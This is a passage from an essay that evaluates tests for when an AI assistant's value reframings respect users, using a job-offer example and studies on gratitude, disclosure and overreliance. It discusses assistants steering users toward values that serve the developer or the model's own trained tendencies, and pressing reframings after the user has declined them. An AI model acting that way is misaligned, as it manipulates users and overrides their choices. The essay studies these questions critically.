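In one of Forethought's examples, a product manager at the bank Monzo feels an urge to do something else and asks for options. In the model answer, the assistant lists several, such as joining a younger company, then asks whether the urge comes from the daily work, money, a wish for more meaning or impact, or a general sense that it's time for a change. The user picks monotony and a wish for meaning, and the assistant asks which of four things they mean by "meaningful".

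This is a good way to reframe a request, because the user gets options first and chooses between several explanations. But Forethought wanted the assistant to mention impact partly because it wants AI models to benefit society as well as the user. So an option that the assistant had its own reason to offer may have influenced the user's answer.

The words "either now or in hindsight" also make Forethought's test easy to pass. Users may thank an AI for a flattering reply right away, or come to thank it for a domineering reply because that reply changed what they care about.

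Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines this second possibility through a choice between a high-paying job with eighty-hour weeks and a lower-paying one that leaves time for family. If you realise that you would be glad to have taken the second job, that seems a good reason to take it. But the same reasoning would justify taking a drug that makes you happy with terrible choices. It also fails when you would be glad whichever option you took, because it then supports both.

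*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) applies the problem to decisions people make for someone else. An old circus clown in Paris blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. His gratitude doesn't justify what his father did. Howard proposes considering how the son would feel under each option. If his father had left his legs unbroken, he would probably have been glad of that too, and with good reason. His actual gladness might just be his way of coping with the few options his father had left him.

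Suppose Reply C persuades the user to turn down the job, and a year later they thank the assistant. They may value the relationship more because the assistant told them it was what they really cared about. The job has also gone to someone else, so they have a reason to make peace with the decision. Following Howard, we should also ask how they would have felt if nobody had mentioned the relationship. If they would have moved and been just as glad, their thanks aren't evidence for Reply C. If they would have moved and wished someone had asked about their partner, they had reason to want the subject raised, though Reply B would have raised it too.

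Psychiatrists face a version of this problem when they treat patients against their will. They may expect these patients to be grateful afterwards, which some call the "thank you" test. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later considered their involuntary admission justified or their treatment beneficial. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a study in ten European countries, 62.6% of the 1,353 patients interviewed after three months approved of their admission. The researchers interviewed only two thirds of the patients, so they don't know what the rest thought.

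A chatbot's question is much milder than a forced admission, so these rates don't carry over to it. But they show how often an adviser who expects to be thanked later could be wrong. People can also be glad of a result and still object to how they were treated. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites another study in which about half the committed patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person.

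### Who does the interpreting?

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Agency*, start from the user's part in reflection instead of their gratitude. They propose five principles for AI journaling tools:

- **Internal origination:** the user starts the reflection, and insights come from the user.
- **Calibrated responsiveness:** the tool adjusts its help to the user's state, and the user can accept, postpone or reject it.
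- **Reflective ambiguity:** the tool leaves room for several interpretations.
- **Transparency of mediation:** the user can see how the tool reached an interpretation.
- **Self-continuity and ethical flourishing:** the tool supports growth over time in line with the user's core values, while encouraging critical reflection.

Kim and colleagues examined six apps and surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of them. Sixteen wanted to begin their reflections always or mostly by themselves, and the other four wanted an equal balance with the AI. Thirteen disagreed that a journal entry rephrased by AI would reflect their own thoughts. All 20 found it moderately or very helpful when AI expanded an entry, for instance with prompts, but only 15 said the same of AI summaries.

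In these answers, respondents favoured questions over verdicts. But when asked what the AI should do after misreading an entry, 11 people wanted an easy way to correct it, and nobody chose a follow-up question. The sample is tiny, and Kim and colleagues warn that preferences may not match long-term outcomes.

Internal origination, read strictly, is too strict for a general assistant. It would rule out Reply B because the user didn't ask to reflect on the move. People open a journal to reflect, but this user opened the chat to prepare for a negotiation, and they can't start reflecting on something they have overlooked. The principle works better as a rule that the user decides what the partner's wish means.

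### Checking the reply

An assistant can apply the simplest tests to its own reply before sending it. One is whether the reframing is based on something the user said. If the assistant refers to the remark about the partner, the user can explain what they meant by it.

This test can mislead because people misdescribe their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as the main reason they wanted AI help with emails, but it didn't predict which emails they wanted help with. They also cited quality and personalisation more often than their choices justified, perhaps because these reasons sounded professional. An assistant could quote such a user accurately and still base a reframing on a reason that didn't influence their choices.

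Using someone's words is also different from speaking for them. In *Rewriting the Self*, an AI turned participants' own accounts into first-person reframings. Some felt it had expressed their thoughts more clearly. Others felt it had violated their autonomy by speaking as them, and one compared it to watching themselves act in a television drama.

The assistant should also give the help the user asked for, which limits the harm from a wrong guess. But a reply can pass this test and still bury the reframing. Forethought tested a case where an executive at an AI company was about to meet teams competing for computing power. The assistants went into the details of the teams' plans when they could have questioned whether one meeting was a good way to make such an important decision. Three pages of salary tactics with a question about the partner at the end would have the same fault.

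The user should be able to decline the suggested value easily. It helps to word the value as a possibility and to continue with the salary question whatever the user answers. This protects the user's right to refuse, but a declined suggestion can still influence their judgment. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. Participants already trusted the summaries less than user reviews, so telling them to be more sceptical might not have helped.

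Finally, the length of the reframing should be proportional to the stakes. A possible break-up deserves more than a passing clause, and a slightly longer commute may deserve nothing. But high stakes increase the harm from a wrong reframing as well as from a missing one. If the partner is controlling and the job is the user's way out, the remark that the partner wants to stay describes an obstacle. An assistant that misses this could do serious harm with a long passage about deciding together.

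Forethought would also set a lower bar for offering reframings to users who seem receptive. This avoids annoying people, but people who agree easily would get the most reframings, while those who rarely hear disagreement might get the fewest.

### Disclosing where a value comes from

A suggested value might come from the user's remark, from what many people say in similar situations, or from a tendency the model acquired in training. Users can judge a suggestion better if they know its source. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, recommends that an assistant show what outcome it is promoting and whose objective that serves. It should also show which personal details it used and how they changed its argument.

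Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of disclosure in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, such as a description of a favourite food, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue their sentences. Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers measured how much of each finished text came from the AI.

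| What participants did before writing | What they saw of the AI's values |
|---|---|
| Answered the values questions | Nothing |
| Nothing further | The AI's values |
| Answered the values questions | The AI's values |
| Answered the values questions | The AI's values beside their own |

On average, the three groups that saw the AI's values relied on it about 20% less than the group that saw nothing. The difference was statistically significant only for people who saw the AI's values before answering any questions about their own. AI text made up 24% of their writing, compared with 36% in the group that saw nothing. Gao and colleagues expected reliance to fall further when participants could compare the AI's values with their own, but found no such effect.

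The result is hard to attribute to disclosure alone because the group that saw nothing answered the values questions before writing, while the group with the significant reduction answered them afterwards. The reduction was not significant in either group that answered the questions first. The statistical test also appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

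Even if disclosure caused the reduction, the chart may simply have reminded participants that an AI can have a slant, rather than led them to resist the values shown. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral towards those values, and Gao and colleagues didn't compare the chart with a plain warning. Relying less on an AI is also not always an improvement, because a user might reject good suggestions along with bad ones.

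For the job offer, this modestly supports a short statement such as "I may be giving too much weight to living together", but it doesn't support a chart comparing the assistant's values with the user's. Disclosure can also fail when people understand it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, participants clearly noticed that the AI had tailored its advice to their circumstances, but their rankings of the options still moved towards the AI's.

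Another test is whether the developer benefits if the user accepts the value. An assistant that finds a deep need for reflection in every user, then offers a paid plan with longer conversations, deserves suspicion. But this test can mislead. A user may need to talk through a decision over several days, even if that also keeps them subscribed, and advice to close the app and call their partner could be wrong even if it earns the developer nothing. Users rarely know enough about a company's incentives to apply this test, so outside evaluators would have to do it.

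### Does the user still agree later?

The remaining test is whether the user still accepts the reframing after a delay, after hearing a rival reframing, and after time away from the assistant. A week's delay lets politeness and momentary enthusiasm fade. A rival, such as an equally persuasive case that financial security matters most, shows whether the user will accept any well-written suggestion. During time away, the assistant can't repeat its own account of the user.

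A change that lasts can still be a mistake, as the earlier experiments with false feedback showed, and a tired user may forget a good point. *Who's in Charge?* labelled unclear cases of distorted values "unknown" by default. This is sensible because a user who expresses no regret may have gained something or may only have been converted.

Repeated experience with an assistant doesn't necessarily help people judge it. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants weren't told whether an assistant had been right. Their confidence moved towards its position by 43 to 46 percentage points, whether its record was helpful, mixed or unhelpful. Participants in an earlier experiment did get feedback, and how much they relied on the assistant came to depend on its record. Users almost never get such feedback on a suggested value,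 because nobody can tell them the next day whether it was theirs.

### The job offer under each test

Applied to the three replies, the tests give these results:

| Test | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the user's words | Suggests no value | Yes | Not for putting the relationship first |
| Request still served | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Easy to decline | Nothing to decline | Yes | No |
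| Source disclosed | Nothing to disclose | Partly | No |
| Prominence fits the stakes | Not if the move is unsettled | Yes | No |
| No benefit to the developer | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
| Acceptance lasts | Doesn't apply | Unknown | Unknown |

Reply A fails only the prominence test, and only if the user hasn't already decided on the move. Without that test, an assistant could pass all the others by never raising anything.

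Reply B only partly discloses its source. It mentions the remark about the partner but doesn't explain why the assistant chose that remark over, say, the user's pension. Explaining this would take longer than asking the question, so a few words such as "this may not be an issue" are probably enough.

Even if the user still agreed with Reply C a week later and after hearing a good argument for the other side, that would only be evidence about the value. It wouldn't change the reply's other results in the table.

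Now suppose the user writes, "I don't want advice about the move, just help with the salary." Reply B's question was easy to decline, but this user has already declined it, and asking anyway would ignore the refusal. Reply A is now the best reply, even though the stakes haven't changed.

A refusal doesn't cover everything connected with the move. If the contract requires the user to repay relocation costs on leaving within two years, the assistant should say so, because that affects what the offer is worth. The right response is less clear if the user then mentions that their partner hasn't heard about the offer. Forethought's draft gives support both for speaking and for staying silent, since a person with integrity might feel that they ought to say something, but the user has made it clear that this would be unwelcome. The assistant could ask once whether the user wants to hear a concern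 about the move, though even that reopens the subject.

### When the tests conflict

People who prioritize the user's authority would put the refusal first and stay silent about the partner. Next, they would want the AI to serve the request and take its evidence from the user's words. They would give less weight to the stakes, because competent adults may take serious risks with their own lives.

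People who prioritize the user's welfare would first consider the stakes and whether the user might later regret the assistant's silence. They would accept a brief intrusion to prevent a serious and irreversible loss. Since the assistant may be wrong, they would still want the user to be able to decline the suggested value easily, but they would let the assistant raise it again if new facts came up.

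The two sides also disagree about evidence. Klingefjord and colleagues want a model to offer values that other people have learned, some of which won't appear in the user's message. Requiring evidence in the user's own words would rule out many of the surprising suggestions that make the proposal attractive. Someone who puts welfare first could allow these suggestions if the assistant says where they come from, for example by saying that other couples found it useful to set a date to review the move. This seems a reasonable exception, because the assistant is offering an idea without claiming that the user already holds it.

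The user may also have too much at stake to wait. If the employer wants an answer on Friday, the user can't spend a week seeing whether they still agree with the reframing. They can consider a rival reframing now, or close the chat and talk to their partner that evening. The full test of lasting acceptance is more useful to researchers, who can use it to find out which kinds of reframing are worth a user's time.

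### A trial with decoys

To run such a test, researchers could recruit 600 people who each have a real decision to make within a month. Before any conversation, participants would write down what matters to them. An assistant would then help all of them with what they asked for, and the researchers would assign them at random to three groups of 200:

- The assistant adds the value it has inferred for the participant.
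- The assistant adds a plausible decoy, which is a value it inferred for someone else facing a similar decision and which nothing the participant has written supports.
- The assistant adds no reframing, but privately records the value it would have suggested.

The assistant would have to argue equally well for both kinds of value, and independent raters would check that the decoys were just as flattering. The researchers would exclude people in danger or crisis and tell all participants in advance that some suggestions might not suit them. They would reveal the decoys after a week, before anyone had to decide.

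Participants who received a value would say at once whether they accepted it. A week later, a researcher would ask them again without the assistant present. Suppose these were the results:

| Value suggested | Accepted at once | Accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred value | 80% | 60% |
| Decoy | 65% | 25% |

The gap grows from 15 percentage points to 35 because agreement with the decoys falls faster. If the researchers had matched the two kinds of suggestion well, this would be good evidence that the model had learned something about the individual participants. It would also show that the first "yes" was a poor guide, as expected from the earlier calculation about acceptance.

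One simple explanation of all four figures is that half the inferred values are right, participants accept 95% of these both at once and a week later, and they accept the wrong ones as often as the decoys at both times. Of the 200 people who received an inferred value, 160 would then accept it at once, 95 with a right value and 65 with a wrong one. A week later, 120 would accept it, the same 95 and only 25 with a wrong one. The chance that an accepted value was right would therefore rise from 59% to 79%, even though the model's guesses had not changed.

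Other explanations fit too. An inferred value may be easier to remember than a decoy because it refers to something the participant said. The model's wrong guesses may also be more convincing than decoys because the model tailored them to the participant. If so, fewer than half of its guesses might be right.

The group that received no reframing would also help show whether agreement in the first group depended on the assistant's suggestion. A week later, these participants would see the value that the assistant had privately recorded for them, listed with several others. If 58% endorsed it, most of the first group's agreement probably didn't depend on the suggestion. If only 30% did, the suggestion had changed people's minds, but the trial wouldn't show whether they had learned something or been talked into it. Giving some of them a strong case for a rival value would help to distinguish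 the two.

Even a wide gap wouldn't show that the value should determine the choice. A participant might truly care about living near the sea and still be right to ignore that when choosing a job. The researchers would therefore need to record what participants chose and why, as well as what they accepted. *Annie, Are You Okay?* warns that a system users like but follow too readily could pass an evaluation based on their impressions.

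Researchers could also measure how participants thought about the decision. *Reflection Before Action* (2025) offers a framework, PROBE, that rates people's reflections before a decision by how many of seven aspects they cover and how fully they develop each one. A participant might reject the suggested value but then consider their partner's career, the cost of moving back and what they would do if the job went badly. If researchers measured only acceptance, they would count that reframing as a failure even though it helped the participant think.
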